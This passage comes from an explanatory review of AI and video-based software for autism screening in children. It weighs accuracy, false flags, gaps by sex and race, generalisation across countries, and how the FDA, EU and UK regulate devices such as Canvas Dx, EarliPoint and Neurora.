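People can also label the parts of a video that software cannot interpret. Rasool and Washington (2026) tested this on 100 videos from the GuessWhat game, half of them showing autistic children. Their software sorted facial expressions into seven emotions and gave each answer a confidence score. When the score was too low or the software gave no answer, vetted online workers labelled the frame instead. A classifier then used the combined information to estimate whether the child was autistic.

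The AUC was 0.54 with AI alone, barely better than guessing, and rose to 0.76 with human help. At the strictest setting, people replaced the AI's labels for 597 of 1,000 frames, and average sensitivity was 66%, compared with 51% at the most lenient setting. Results did not improve steadily as people labelled more frames, and sensitivity varied considerably between rounds of testing.

The researchers call the findings exploratory and say the study did not isolate the effect of the human labels or establish that the system is valid for diagnosis. The labour saving was also modest, because people labelled nearly 60% of the frames. The AUC of 0.54 applies to this use of facial expressions, not to all automated analysis. Honarmand and colleagues' system had an AUC of 0.86 without human ratings of the test videos, though on a different set of children.

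### What happens to a child the software misses

A missed child may wait longer for support. Sohl and colleagues cite evidence that therapy can be less effective when it starts at 27 months instead of 18. In their own study, children who were diagnosed received their diagnosis an average of 39 days after enrolment. The typical wait for a first appointment at Missouri's specialist centres was 180 to 264 days, depending on the child's age. The researchers did not randomly assign families to either route, but the comparison shows how much time a correct early answer might save.

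A negative result may reassure parents who were right to be worried. Megerian and colleagues cite a cohort of more than 20,000 children in which 278 of the 454 eventually diagnosed with autism (61%) had screened negative on a common questionnaire. Those results could have given parents or doctors a reason to wait. A negative result from video software might be especially reassuring because it seems to be based on direct observation, even if the child did nothing unusual in the few minutes filmed.

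A correct flag does not guarantee help either. Megerian and colleagues report that about 60% of US children who fail a screening are neither referred to a specialist nor diagnosed in primary care. So some of the 204 autistic children Gemini would correctly flag could end up no better off than the 119 it would miss.

### What happens to a child the software wrongly flags

Families of wrongly flagged children may worry for months while they wait for an assessment. In its 2016 review of autism screening, the US Preventive Services Task Force said the possible harms include misdiagnosis and anxiety about further testing, particularly if the tests are delayed. It judged the overall harms of screening and treatment likely to be small, but it was considering questionnaires, which can produce far fewer false alarms than the Gemini example.

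At that error rate, unnecessary referrals would also mean longer waits for autistic children already on waiting lists. Gemini would flag about 21% of the children it screened. England has roughly 570,000 births a year, so screening one year group would produce about 122,000 flags. At the March 2026 rate, services there receive about 153,000 new referrals a year for suspected autism, across all ages. If every flag led to a referral, that total would rise by about 80%. A second screening step could remove many of the flags, but it would need staff too.

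Some wrongly flagged children need help with something else. *Infant and dyadic assessment in early community-based screening for autism spectrum disorder* reports preliminary diagnoses for 45 children who had screened positive. Ten were autistic, 13 had an intellectual disability or another developmental condition, and 22 were healthy. Megerian and colleagues argue that the 15 children with false positives in their study could benefit from some of the same early support as autistic children. This is a reasonable argument for referring such children, but a weaker one for labelling them autistic. A child with a language disorder may need speech therapy, and a mistaken autism diagnosis could send the family to a different programme.

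If the assessment does not correct a wrong flag, the consequences can last for years. The intensive therapy in Geraldine Dawson's 2010 trial took two years, which is a large commitment for a child who does not need it. A diagnosis also stays in medical and school records.

A wrong suggestion from software can influence the clinician who is supposed to catch these errors. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians real case notes, some with suggestions from an AI tool that looks for signs of autism in text. Trainees were right 69% of the time when the tool was right, but never when it was wrong. Clinicians who had finished their training were right 67% of the time even when the tool was wrong. The percentages imply that trainees made only about four decisions with a wrong suggestion, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.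 The tool read notes rather than videos, but a doctor with little experience of autism might defer to a video system in the same way.

### How often clinicians and questionnaires are wrong

Supporters of the software can reply that it should be compared with current practice, which also produces errors. In the Canvas Dx study, the second specialist disagreed with the first on 21% of the children. In Leroy and colleagues' study, clinicians without AI suggestions were right about 67% of the time, although they had only written notes and the researchers had chosen a range of cases, including some the tool got wrong. Neither figure is the error rate of a full assessment, but they show that clinicians' judgements are an imperfect standard.

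Screening software competes more directly with questionnaires. The most widely used are versions of the Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers (M-CHAT), which *Screening for autistic spectrum disorder in early childhood* describes as designed for children aged 16 to 30 months. In the current version, a parent answers 20 questions about behaviour such as pretend play and repetitive movement, then has a follow-up interview about any worrying answers.

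*Screening and diagnostic tools for autism spectrum disorder* combined six studies of this version, covering 10,756 children, and found a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 98%. A child who tested positive had a 97% chance of being autistic in a group where half the children were autistic, but only a 42% chance in a group where 2% were. In the earlier example of 10,000 children, a test with that sensitivity and specificity would find about 252 of the 323 autistic children and wrongly flag 194 others. The trained Gemini model would find fewer of the autistic children and wrongly flag ten times as many others.

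The questionnaires do not always perform so well. In the cohort where 61% of autistic children had screened negative, sensitivity was only 39%. The difference may arise partly because researchers in many studies do not fully assess children who screen negative, so they never find some of the autistic children the screening missed. *Single and Repeat Screening with the Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers-Revised* (Parikh and Ozonoff, 2023) avoided this problem by assessing all 135 toddlers in a group at higher likelihood of autism, whatever their screening result. Sensitivity and specificity were between 75% and 95%.

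Results were weaker among children who had been at high medical risk as newborns, many of them born extremely early. *Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers in a Neonatal High-Risk Population* found a sensitivity of 62.4% and a specificity of 91.2%, and 31.4% of the children who screened positive were later diagnosed with autism. Gemini's sensitivity after training was almost the same, but it wrongly flagged 20% of the non-autistic children, compared with 9% for the questionnaire.

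Video software might be more useful as a second step, after a questionnaire. *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Toddlers* describes a programme that screened 11,190 children. The questionnaire flagged 459, of whom 33, or 7%, turned out to be autistic. A follow-up interview by community health staff reduced the number flagged to 105, including all 33 autistic children, so 31% of the remaining flags were correct.

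If the trained Gemini model had replaced the interview and made errors at the same rate as in its test, it would have sent about 21 of the 33 autistic children and 85 of the other 426 for assessment. That is almost exactly as many children as the interview sent, but the model would have missed 12 of the autistic children. The comparison may overstate the interview's accuracy if clinicians looked less closely at the children it had cleared. It also assumes that Gemini would do as well with toddlers whose parents were already worried about them as it did with neurotypical children, which is unlikely.

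## Accuracy across sex, ethnicity, age and other conditions

The estimates above of wrongly flagged and missed children use one sensitivity and one specificity for all children. But error rates can differ between girls and boys, between ethnic groups, and between typically developing children and those with another condition. An overall figure can hide a high error rate in a small group.

### How errors become unequal

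Accuracy differs between groups partly because of which children are in the training data. About 78% of the children whose recordings trained ASDMotion, the Israeli movement detector, were boys, so it had far fewer examples of girls' movements. Many studies give little information about ethnicity. *App Characteristics and Accuracy Metrics of Available Digital Biomarkers for Autism*, a review of four apps, found that only two of the validation studies reported race. In those two, 110 of the 900 participants were Black.

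Unequal diagnosis also biases the labels, because if clinicians under-diagnose autism in a group, some of its autistic children enter the data labelled "not autistic". Kowallik and Schweinberger (2019), in *Sensor-Based Technology for Social Information Processing in Autism*, describe how this could happen to girls. In one study they review, a 3D sensor tracked the gestures of 16 autistic girls and 17 autistic boys during parts of an ADOS-2 assessment. The girls gestured more than the boys, although they had weaker verbal communication skills and more trouble reading mental states from faces. A clinician who expects autistic children to gesture little could overlook such girls. Software trained on that clinician's diagnoses could learn to overlook them too, and a test against similar diagnoses would count each missed girl as a correct result.

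The software may also work less well in some homes than in others. *Machine Learning Models for Early Autism Spectrum Disorder Detection* notes that social behaviour, language and recording environments vary across populations. Loose clothing can hide the elbows and knees that pose software must locate, and dim light can make a face harder to track. Skin tone can also matter. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of up to 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Newer software may do better, but developers need to check. Even when tracking is perfect, customs can affect the results, because a child who has learned not to stare at adults may make little eye contact for reasons unrelated to autism.

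### What a test on six girls can show

Barami and colleagues tested ASDMotion separately on 15 boys and six girls. Measured against the students' original labels, precision was 35.6% for boys (95% confidence interval 27.4% to 52.6%) and 39.9% for girls (16.9% to 63.0%). The difference was not significant, but this is weak evidence that precision is similar for both sexes, because the girls' interval is compatible with anywhere from about one in six to nearly two-thirds of flagged frames being correct.

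The widths of the two intervals suggest that a study this small would need a difference in precision of nearly 40 percentage points between boys and girls to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If precision were 50% for boys and 25% for girls, the study would miss the difference about half the time. Six of the 21 children had Arabic as their primary language, which is also too few for a useful comparison. Because all 21 were autistic, the study could not show whether ASDMotion wrongly flags non-autistic girls more often than non-autistic boys.

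### SenseToKnow in primary care

SenseToKnow, an app developed by Dawson and Sapiro at Duke University, has had a larger test. A toddler sits on a parent's lap for about ten minutes, watches short films on a tablet and pops bubbles on the screen. An examiner calls the child's name three times from behind. The software calculates 23 measures from the camera and touchscreen, including where the child looks, how the head and face move, how often the child blinks and how quickly they respond to their name. It does not measure repetitive behaviour, so its accuracy does not show how accurately software can detect hand-flapping.

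In *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping*, Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues (2023) tested the app on 475 toddlers during check-ups at four primary care clinics. Of these, 49 were autistic, 98 had a developmental or language delay without autism, and 328 were considered neurotypical. The app distinguished the autistic toddlers from the neurotypical ones with an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 80.8%. The researchers calculate that if 2% of toddlers were autistic, 8.8% of those the app flagged would be autistic.

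The table gives the results by sex, race and ethnicity, leaving out the toddlers with delays.

| Group | Autistic toddlers flagged | Neurotypical toddlers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | 10 of 11 | 28 of 170 (16%) |
| Boys | 33 of 38 | 35 of 158 (22%) |
| White | 19 of 23 | 44 of 255 (17%) |
| Black | 10 of 11 | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Other or more than one race | 14 of 15 | 6 of 45 (13%) |
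| Hispanic or Latino | 12 of 13 | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 31 of 36 | 61 of 306 (20%) |

The app wrongly flagged 46% of the neurotypical Black toddlers, compared with 17% of the White ones. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand studies. The size of the gap is uncertain because the rate for Black toddlers is based on only 28 children, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 64%.

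The paper's abstract emphasises that sensitivity was similar across groups. This is weaker evidence of equal performance than it appears, because finding 10 of 11 autistic children is compatible with a true sensitivity between about 62% and 98%. Perochon and colleagues report the gap in specificity in their discussion and call for larger studies. A later review, *AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the Early Identification of Autism*, nevertheless describes the app's performance as consistent across racial groups.

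#### Possible reasons for the gap

Poor recordings might explain some of the false flags. The app gives each session a quality score based on how much usable data it collected. When the score was below 75%, the app flagged all ten autistic toddlers but also 12 of the 18 neurotypical ones. If face tracking failed more often on darker skin, the app could have flagged more Black toddlers for that reason. Comparing quality scores by race would help test this.

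The sample's make-up could also have contributed. Black children were 22% of the autistic toddlers but only 9% of the neurotypical ones, so the algorithm might have learned to treat anything distinctive about their recordings as a sign of autism. However, Hispanic children were 27% of the autistic toddlers and 7% of the neurotypical ones, and the app wrongly flagged few of them.

Some of the 13 Black toddlers might have had undiagnosed autism, because only children with a positive questionnaire or a parent's or doctor's concern received a full assessment, although the researchers also checked every child's health records up to age four. But about ten of the 28 would need to have been autistic to lower the rate of false flags to that of the White toddlers, so missed diagnoses are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

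Existing screening is also unequal. Perochon and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 children in which 14.6% of positive results on the M-CHAT questionnaire were correct, and the share was lower for girls and children of colour. Combining the questionnaire with the app raised the AUC to 0.97. That figure probably overstates the accuracy of the combination, because the questionnaire had also helped determine which toddlers were assessed for autism.

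#### Age and use at home

Specificity varied little with age, ranging from 79% to 84% across three age bands. Sensitivity is less certain, particularly for the youngest band (under 18.5 months), which included only five autistic toddlers.

The app has also worked well outside clinics. In *Validation of a Mobile App for Remote Autism Screening in Toddlers* (Krishnappa Babu, Di Martino and colleagues, 2024), caregivers used it at home on their own phones and tablets with 620 toddlers, 188 of whom were later diagnosed as autistic. The AUC was 0.92, with a sensitivity of 83.0% and a specificity of 93.3%. These overall figures do not show whether the gap for Black toddlers persisted.

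### Recordings from new settings and countries

Accuracy often falls when researchers test a program on recordings unlike its training data. For *Automated AI based identification of autism spectrum disorder from home videos*, Kim, Do and colleagues (2025) asked parents in South Korea to film three tasks of about a minute each: calling the child's name, showing the child a gesture to copy, and rolling a ball back and forth. The paper describes the sample as 510 children, but 510 is the number of videos, and only 442 children were eligible.

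The system had an AUC of 0.83 and an accuracy of 75% on test videos of 90 children. On 158 additional videos the AUC was 0.73, so the chance of scoring a random autistic child below a random typical one rose from 17% to 27%. The researchers call this external validation, but they describe the extra videos as noisy and don't say they came from a new hospital or country. The test therefore mainly shows how well the system works on rougher recordings, and accuracy could fall further in a different population.

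Some of the system's measures depend on how a family talks and plays. The system timed children's responses to their names less reliably because caregivers spoke differently, and it did not always detect the ball. It also records physical contact whenever a parent's wrist enters the rectangle around the child. Recorded contact averaged 3.8 seconds in videos of autistic children and 0.7 seconds in videos of typical children, so parents who often guide a child by touch could raise the child's score.

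Using age and sex raised the system's AUC from 0.80 to 0.83. If boys made up a larger share of the autistic children than of the typical ones in the training data, the system could give a girl a lower score than a boy for the same behaviour. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that autistic girls were underrepresented. They also found that the autistic children the system missed tended to have milder symptoms.

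#### Videos from Bangladesh

In an earlier study, *Detecting Developmental Delay and Autism Through Machine Learning Models Using Home Videos*, Tariq, Fleming and colleagues (2019) compared two countries directly, using human raters instead of computer vision. They collected 159 videos through a children's hospital in Dhaka. Raters in the United States who did not speak Bengali answered 31 questions about each child's behaviour, and a classifier used their answers to estimate whether the child was autistic.

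A classifier trained on US videos scored 94% on other US videos but only about 54% on the Bangladeshi ones. The paper sometimes uses "accuracy" to mean AUC, so it is unclear which measure this is. An AUC of 54% would be barely better than guessing, and an accuracy of 54% would be worse than the 65% achieved by labelling every Bangladeshi child "not autistic". A classifier trained on the Bangladeshi videos also did worse abroad, falling from 84% to 73%.

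People watched the videos, so failures of face or pose tracking cannot explain these results. The raters could not understand what the children said, which may be part of the reason. The US videos showed only autistic and neurotypical children, while 50 of the Bangladeshi videos showed children with speech and language conditions. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of testing in another country from the effect of adding children who are harder to classify.

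The Bangladeshi families also differed in income, which was above 30,000 taka for 96% of the autistic children's families and 26% of the typical children's families. A program trained directly on such videos could learn to associate expensive clothes with autism.

More recently, Honarmand and colleagues trained Gemini on clinicians' ratings. Their data also included 135 videos from Bangladesh, 21 of them in the test set. Only nine of those 21 children were autistic, so missing one more autistic child would lower sensitivity in that group by 11 percentage points. The overall results cannot establish how well the model works in Bangladesh.

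The preprint *Deep AI model for autism detection using naturalistic behavioral videos* is more encouraging, reporting high accuracy from two-minute videos in several outside groups, irrespective of sex or age. But its model also analyses face shape, which varies with ancestry, so testing its accuracy by ethnicity would be especially important.

### Distinguishing autism from other conditions

Many of the non-autistic children in a clinic have another condition, but several studies tested software only against typical development.

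| Study | Non-autistic children in the test |
|---|---|
| Barami and colleagues (ASDMotion) | None |
| Li and colleagues | Typically developing only |
| Kim and colleagues | Typically developing only |
| Honarmand and colleagues | Neurotypical only |
| Tariq and colleagues | 54 typical, 50 with speech and language conditions |
| Perochon and colleagues | 328 neurotypical, 98 with developmental or language delay |
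| Megerian and colleagues (Canvas Dx) | 40 neurotypical, 263 with other conditions |

The contrast was particularly sharp in Kim and colleagues' study because the typical children had normal results on every screening test, no language delay, no premature birth and no autistic parent or sibling. Few children seen in a clinic would fit this description.

#### Developmental and language delay

SenseToKnow was less accurate at distinguishing autistic toddlers from the 98 with a developmental or language delay. Its AUC for this comparison was 0.83, and it wrongly flagged 25 of the 98. Perochon and colleagues caution that differences in language ability between the groups may have inflated even this result. For 78 of the 98, the diagnosis came only from health records.

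The app's measures seem to reflect more than delay in general, since an algorithm that used them to separate delayed toddlers from neurotypical ones had an AUC of only 0.65. In the Bangladeshi study, a classifier separated autism from speech and language conditions with an AUC of 0.85. Its specificity averaged 77% but varied widely across three rounds of testing, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

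#### ADHD

About 40% to 60% of autistic people also have an ADHD diagnosis, according to Aikat, Carpenter and colleagues (2026) in *Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children*. They used the SenseToKnow app with 183 children aged three to eight: 41 neurotypical children, 53 with autism, 48 with ADHD and 41 with both. After correction for multiple tests, autism was associated with 21 of the app's 23 measures and ADHD with none. No measure differed significantly between autistic children with and without ADHD.

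The clearest differences between autism and ADHD involved attention to people. While children watched a film of two people talking, the app measured how closely their gaze followed the speaker. The average correlation was 0.31 for children with autism alone and 0.47 for those with ADHD alone. But the groups overlapped considerably. If the scores were normally distributed, a random child with autism alone would score lower than a random child with ADHD alone about 73% of the time.

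The results may also partly reflect differences in developmental level. The average developmental quotient, a measure similar to IQ, was 83 in the autism-only group, 108 in the ADHD-only group and 116 in the neurotypical group. The researchers adjusted for age but not for this difference, because it was closely tied to autism in their sample. A group of non-autistic children with intellectual disability would help show how much of the pattern is specific to autism. The study included only 11 Black children, one of them neurotypical, so it could not investigate the high rate of false flags in the earlier study.

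Princeton Engineering's news story *Digital screening tool distinguishes autism from ADHD* (2026) makes a stronger claim than the paper. Aikat and colleagues compared groups and say their study was not designed to classify individual children. According to Princeton Engineering, Sapiro's team is working with the US Food and Drug Administration to develop the app as a diagnostic tool for clinicians.

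#### Tics and stereotypies without autism

Neither SenseToKnow study had a separate group for children with tics or for non-autistic children with stereotypies. The app does not try to detect tics, but they could still affect its results. In the primary care study, head movements alone distinguished autistic from neurotypical toddlers with an AUC of 0.86, so a child who often jerks their head because of a tic might receive a higher score.

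The problem is more direct for software that treats stereotypies as evidence of autism. After one clear episode of flapping, Li and colleagues' scoring system could give a "high risk" rating to any of the typically developing children whom Harris, Mahone and Singer followed.

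## What should be shown before clinical use

A company must usually satisfy a medical-device regulator before selling software for diagnosing autism. In the United States, it must show how often the software agrees with clinicians, but it does not have to show that using the software benefits children. Research guidelines recommend more evidence, but they are voluntary. Parents and doctors can also use software that no regulator has checked.

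### The US device class

In June 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the product now called Canvas Dx, which combines questionnaires with human analysts' answers about home videos. Cognoa applied through the de novo pathway, which is for new types of device with low to moderate risk (Eglovitch, 2021, *FDA authorizes new device to help diagnose pediatric autism*). The decision created a legal class called "pediatric autism spectrum disorder diagnosis aid" (21 CFR 882.1491). Later products in the class can use the simpler 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

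Every device in the class must also meet special controls, reproduced with the FDA's clearance letter in Innolitics' *Canvas Dx* (2025). The company must test the device under the expected conditions of use and compare its results with an established method of diagnosis. It must report sensitivity, specificity and the shares of positive and negative results that are correct. It must also describe the algorithm in detail, analyse hazards and security threats, and show that the intended users can operate the device correctly. On the label, the company must summarise the clinical testing and explain how it chose its cut-offs.

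The controls set no minimum accuracy. They do not mention results by sex or ethnicity, children with other conditions, or consent for the recordings used in training. The FDA can raise these issues when it reviews a particular device, but a company could meet the written controls with a study of mostly White boys.

The label must also state that the device is not for use as a stand-alone diagnostic. In the presentation *FDA Perspective*, Gupta (2025), whose FDA team reviews these products, describes their output as "a statistical estimate of whether an individual may have ASD". Clinicians are supposed to combine that estimate with other evidence, but a label cannot ensure that they do, and Gupta lists overreliance among the risks of digital diagnostic devices. In a small study by Leroy and colleagues, trainees followed an AI tool's wrong suggestions, which shows how overreliance could happen.

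Company announcements can also confuse people about what the FDA has decided. According to The Transmitter's *Green light for diagnostic autism app raises questions, concerns*, Cognoa announced in 2018 that its app had been designated a Class II diagnostic device, about three years before the FDA classified it that way.

### Updating Canvas Dx after clearance

In April 2025 the FDA cleared Canvas Dx again, with a predetermined change control plan that lets Cognoa make specified changes without a new application. Cognoa can move the cut-offs, retrain the algorithm on data from routine use, and add questions about behaviour that parents, doctors or video analysts can already observe. It has to test each change, but it did no new clinical testing for the 2025 application and relied on the original study of 425 children.

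Such a plan could keep the device accurate as the children referred for assessment change. It could also make published results out of date, since a doctor in 2027 might use different cut-offs from those in the 2022 paper. Cognoa would need to publish each version's accuracy for doctors to know what a result means. The plan allows new inputs only if they are of the existing types, so replacing the human analysts with computer vision would probably require a new application.

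A developer whose system runs on a general model such as Gemini would find a plan like this harder to write. Google decides when to change or withdraw the model, and a new version might describe the same video differently.

### EarliPoint

EarliPoint, made by EarliTec Diagnostics, tracks children's eyes while they watch videos of social situations. The FDA first cleared it in 2022 for children aged 16 to 30 months. In March 2026 the agency extended the age range to seven years, for children whose development already worries a parent, caregiver or health professional. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) shows that EarliPoint has no change control plan.

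The device's score typically falls between −30 and +30. A score of 0 or less is "consistent with autism", a score above 3 is "not consistent with autism", and anything in between is borderline, a category added in 2026. The counts in Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* (2026), a copy of the FDA's summary, give these results for children aged 31 to 95 months.

| EarliPoint result | Autistic | Not autistic |
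|---|---|---|
| Consistent with autism | 155 | 36 |
| Borderline | 43 | 65 |
| Not consistent with autism | 46 | 132 |
| Total | 244 | 233 |

The summary reports a sensitivity of 77.1% and a specificity of 78.6% for this age group. Both figures leave out the 108 borderline children. Of all 244 autistic children in the table, EarliPoint identified 63.5%.

For the older children, a negative result is also weaker evidence than the summary suggests. The summary reports a likelihood ratio of 0.18 for a negative result in both age groups, meaning that a negative result was about a fifth as common in autistic children as in the others. That is correct for the toddlers, but the counts for the older children give (46/244) / (132/233), or 0.33, so the published figure looks like a copying error. About one in four of the older children with a negative result was autistic, compared with half of all the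 older children.

The accuracy figures also exclude 252 of the 1,064 children across both age groups because clinicians were unsure of their diagnosis. EarliTec had a reason to exclude them, since a device cannot be fairly marked wrong against a diagnosis that the clinician doubts. But these are the children for whom a doctor would most want help. In the toddler trial, including them lowered sensitivity from 78.0% to 71.0% and specificity from 85.4% to 80.7%, according to figures cited in *A naturalistic, non-invasive method for capturing biometric data during autism evaluations* (Kamal, Hatvani and colleagues, 2026).

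### Neurora

Kamal's study is about a third product, Argus Cognitive's Neurora. *K243558* (2025), a database entry for Canvas Dx that also lists other devices in its class, dates Neurora's clearance to October 2026.

Neurora analyses a child's gaze, face and voice during an ADOS-2 session. The examiner wears glasses that film the child and track the examiner's own gaze, while a fixed camera records the sound. Software calculates 97 measures, such as how often the child makes eye contact, how often they smile, and the rhythm and pitch of their speech. A person must confirm which face and voice are the child's. A random forest combines the measures with the child's age and sex, using a separate model for each of three levels of spoken language.

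The researchers, many of whom work for Argus Cognitive, enrolled 546 children in the United States and Qatar, mostly aged 2 to 12. Recordings of 458 children were good enough to analyse. The team used recordings of 338 children to develop the system and held back those of the other 120 to test it.

On the 120 test children, Neurora had a sensitivity of 62.3% (95% confidence interval 51.6% to 75.6%) and a specificity of 81.4%. It identified 38 of 61 autistic children. It wrongly flagged two of 35 neurotypical children, but nine of 24 children with other conditions. If 30 of every 100 children referred to a clinic were autistic and the other 70 all had another condition, Neurora would flag about 19 autistic children and 26 others at these rates. This estimate is rough because the second figure is based on only 24 children.

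Kamal and colleagues also report a higher sensitivity, 72.1%, when the system only had to distinguish autistic children from neurotypical ones. Both comparisons included the same 61 autistic children, and leaving out some of the non-autistic children could not change how many autistic children the system found, so the researchers must have used a different cut-off. A clinic could not choose its cut-off this way, because it would not know in advance which children had another condition.

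Some features of the study probably favoured the software. The test children came from the same sites as the children whose data were used to develop it, so this was not external validation. The clinicians who made the reference diagnoses also drew on direct assessments, including the ADOS-2 sessions whose recordings Neurora analysed. The FDA may have considered other test results, or a later version of the system.

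Neurora still requires someone to administer the ADOS-2 session. Kamal and colleagues suggest that a technician or therapist could run the session while a specialist reviews the results elsewhere. This could save specialists' time, but the examiners in the study were trained to research standards, so it remains to be shown that the system works as well with less experienced examiners.

### A possible route for movement detectors

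None of the three authorised products automatically detects hand flapping or rocking, and Kamal and colleagues acknowledge that Neurora does not yet capture gestures or any repetitive behaviour. A company with a flapping detector could not cite any of them as evidence that its own method works.

A detector such as ASDMotion might not need authorisation as a diagnostic aid. Gupta describes QbCheck, a test cleared in 2016 that measures hyperactivity, impulsivity and inattention from a person's responses and their activity on video. It helps clinicians assess ADHD but does not indicate whether a person has the condition. A movement detector could have a similar role if it reported how often a child rocks without estimating whether the child is autistic.

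The evidence would then have to match that role. For a device that measures symptoms, Gupta asks for accuracy, precision and stability over repeated measurements. For one that tracks a person over time, the company may also need to show that it reliably detects clinically important changes. The ASDMotion study did not test whether the software could track change in the same child.

### European law

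The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis. Software that supplies information for diagnostic decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must evaluate the clinical evidence, show a clinical benefit and keep collecting data after release. The regulation counts outcomes related to diagnosis as clinical benefits, so good accuracy may be enough to meet that requirement.

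The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Developers must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is for. They must also keep technical records, state the system's accuracy, and design it so that a person can oversee it and override its output. A company that trained a detector almost entirely on boys would struggle to show that its data represented the girls the detector was meant to assess.

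These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The 2024 Act set a start date of 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or movements, in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Software that only counts hand flaps in a classroom would probably fall outside the ban, because the Act distinguishes detecting a gesture from inferring an emotion. The ban could cover software that reports a flapping child as "distressed", unless it has a genuine medical or safety purpose.

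Software that tried to tell distress from excitement would face the stricter rule, which would make it harder for schools to use it to improve conditions for autistic pupils. A school could instead ask the child or a familiar adult what the movement meant.

### The UK's position

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Great Britain's rules come from older EU directives, which put much diagnostic software in the lowest-risk class and let manufacturers declare their own compliance. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes. Great Britain accepts many devices approved under EU law. Since June 2025, it has required manufacturers to monitor their products more closely after release. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act.

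The health service may not use a product even if it is approved for sale. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidelines for England, tells clinicians not to diagnose autism in children from any autism-specific tool alone. The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend screening all young children for autism. Software that ranks children on a waiting list would therefore have a more plausible case for adoption than software that screens every toddler.

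### Software that avoids these checks

Regulators decide whether software is a medical device largely by the purpose its maker states. The same hand-flapping detector could therefore be regulated as part of a company's product but unregulated as a download from a researcher's web page.

The AI Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. In the United States, researchers can test many non-invasive diagnostic devices without FDA approval if an established method confirms the diagnosis. These exemptions are sensible because nobody could collect evidence about a new system without trying it. But a clinician can download published code and run it on a patient's video outside any study. Routine use for diagnosis could break device rules or professional standards, and a regulator might never learn of it.

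The FDA generally does not enforce device requirements for low-risk wellness apps that only promote a healthy lifestyle. An app that counted a child's rocking and suggested calming activities might qualify. If the company advertised the count as a sign of autism, the app would need authorisation. Even without that claim, a worried parent could interpret the count as a sign of autism.

General chatbots are even easier to obtain. A parent can upload a home video to a vision-language model and ask whether the child is autistic, even though the company does not sell the model for that purpose. The parent would see no summary of clinical testing, and no clinician would have to review the answer. Gemini gave many false positives when Li and colleagues asked it whether children were autistic.

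### Research guidelines

Several guidelines set out what researchers should report when they test medical AI. The guidelines do not include minimum performance standards, but a paper that follows them lets readers judge how far to trust its results.

STARD-AI is a 2025 reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Under it, researchers should state how they found their participants, who made the reference diagnosis, and whether that person knew the software's result. They should account for every child, including those with unusable recordings or indeterminate results, and publish the numbers of correct and incorrect results. For a video study, they should also describe where the recordings came from and how they divided them between training and testing. Jabbar and colleagues' paper on SSBD videos would fall short on the last point.

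TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a reporting guideline for models that estimate the chance of a condition or a future outcome. Researchers following it should justify their sample size, explain how they handled missing data, and describe any steps they took to make the model fair to different groups. They should also report calibration, which is how closely the estimated chances match the actual rates. If a system gives 100 children a 30% chance of being autistic, about 30 of them should be autistic. A system can rank children well, and so have a high AUC, while exaggerating every child's chance. Researchers should also report how patients and the public were involved, which in this field should include autistic people.

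Justifying the sample size would show that most studies described so far are too small. Suppose researchers expect a sensitivity of 80% in girls and want to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. The standard formula gives 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 / 0.10)², or about 62 autistic girls. If one in five of the autistic children referred to a clinic is a girl, the researchers need about 310 autistic children. If 30% of all referred children are autistic, they have to recruit more than 1,000 children in total.

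Reviewers use PROBAST+AI (2025) to check published studies for bias in the choice of participants and data, the measures used to make the prediction, the diagnosis, and the analysis. They would probably question Neurora's recruitment, because the researchers enrolled autistic, neurotypical and other children as separate groups. Testing every eligible child referred, in order of arrival, would give a better idea of how the system performs in a clinic.

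SPIRIT-AI is a guideline for writing the protocol of a trial that compares patients' care with and without AI, and CONSORT-AI is a guideline for reporting the trial's results. Researchers should state which version of the software they used, what happened when a recording was too poor to analyse, and how clinicians acted on the output. DECIDE-AI applies to smaller, earlier studies in which clinicians first use a system with real patients. Such a study could show whether doctors understand a borderline result before a team commits years to a large trial.

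Researchers often follow reporting guidelines only in part. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for heart scans, notes that these guidelines are voluntary and reports average compliance of 63% with one imaging checklist. Journals could improve compliance by rejecting papers that omit essential items, such as whether training and test data came from different children.

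### Evidence that children benefit

A system can be accurate without helping anyone, for example if no support follows the diagnosis.

The paper *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026, shows how rarely AI medical devices are tested for benefit to patients. Its authors searched trial registers and published research for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and 12 had posted results. Three had been tested for effects on patients, such as deaths, illness or readmission to hospital.

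The search may have missed some trials, particularly if a company registered a device under another name. Deaths and readmissions are also poor measures of how well an autism aid works. But the finding fits the 510(k) process, in which a company can show that its product is equivalent to an existing one without showing that either improves care. epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026) advises clinicians to treat FDA clearance as "a floor, not evidence of patient benefit".

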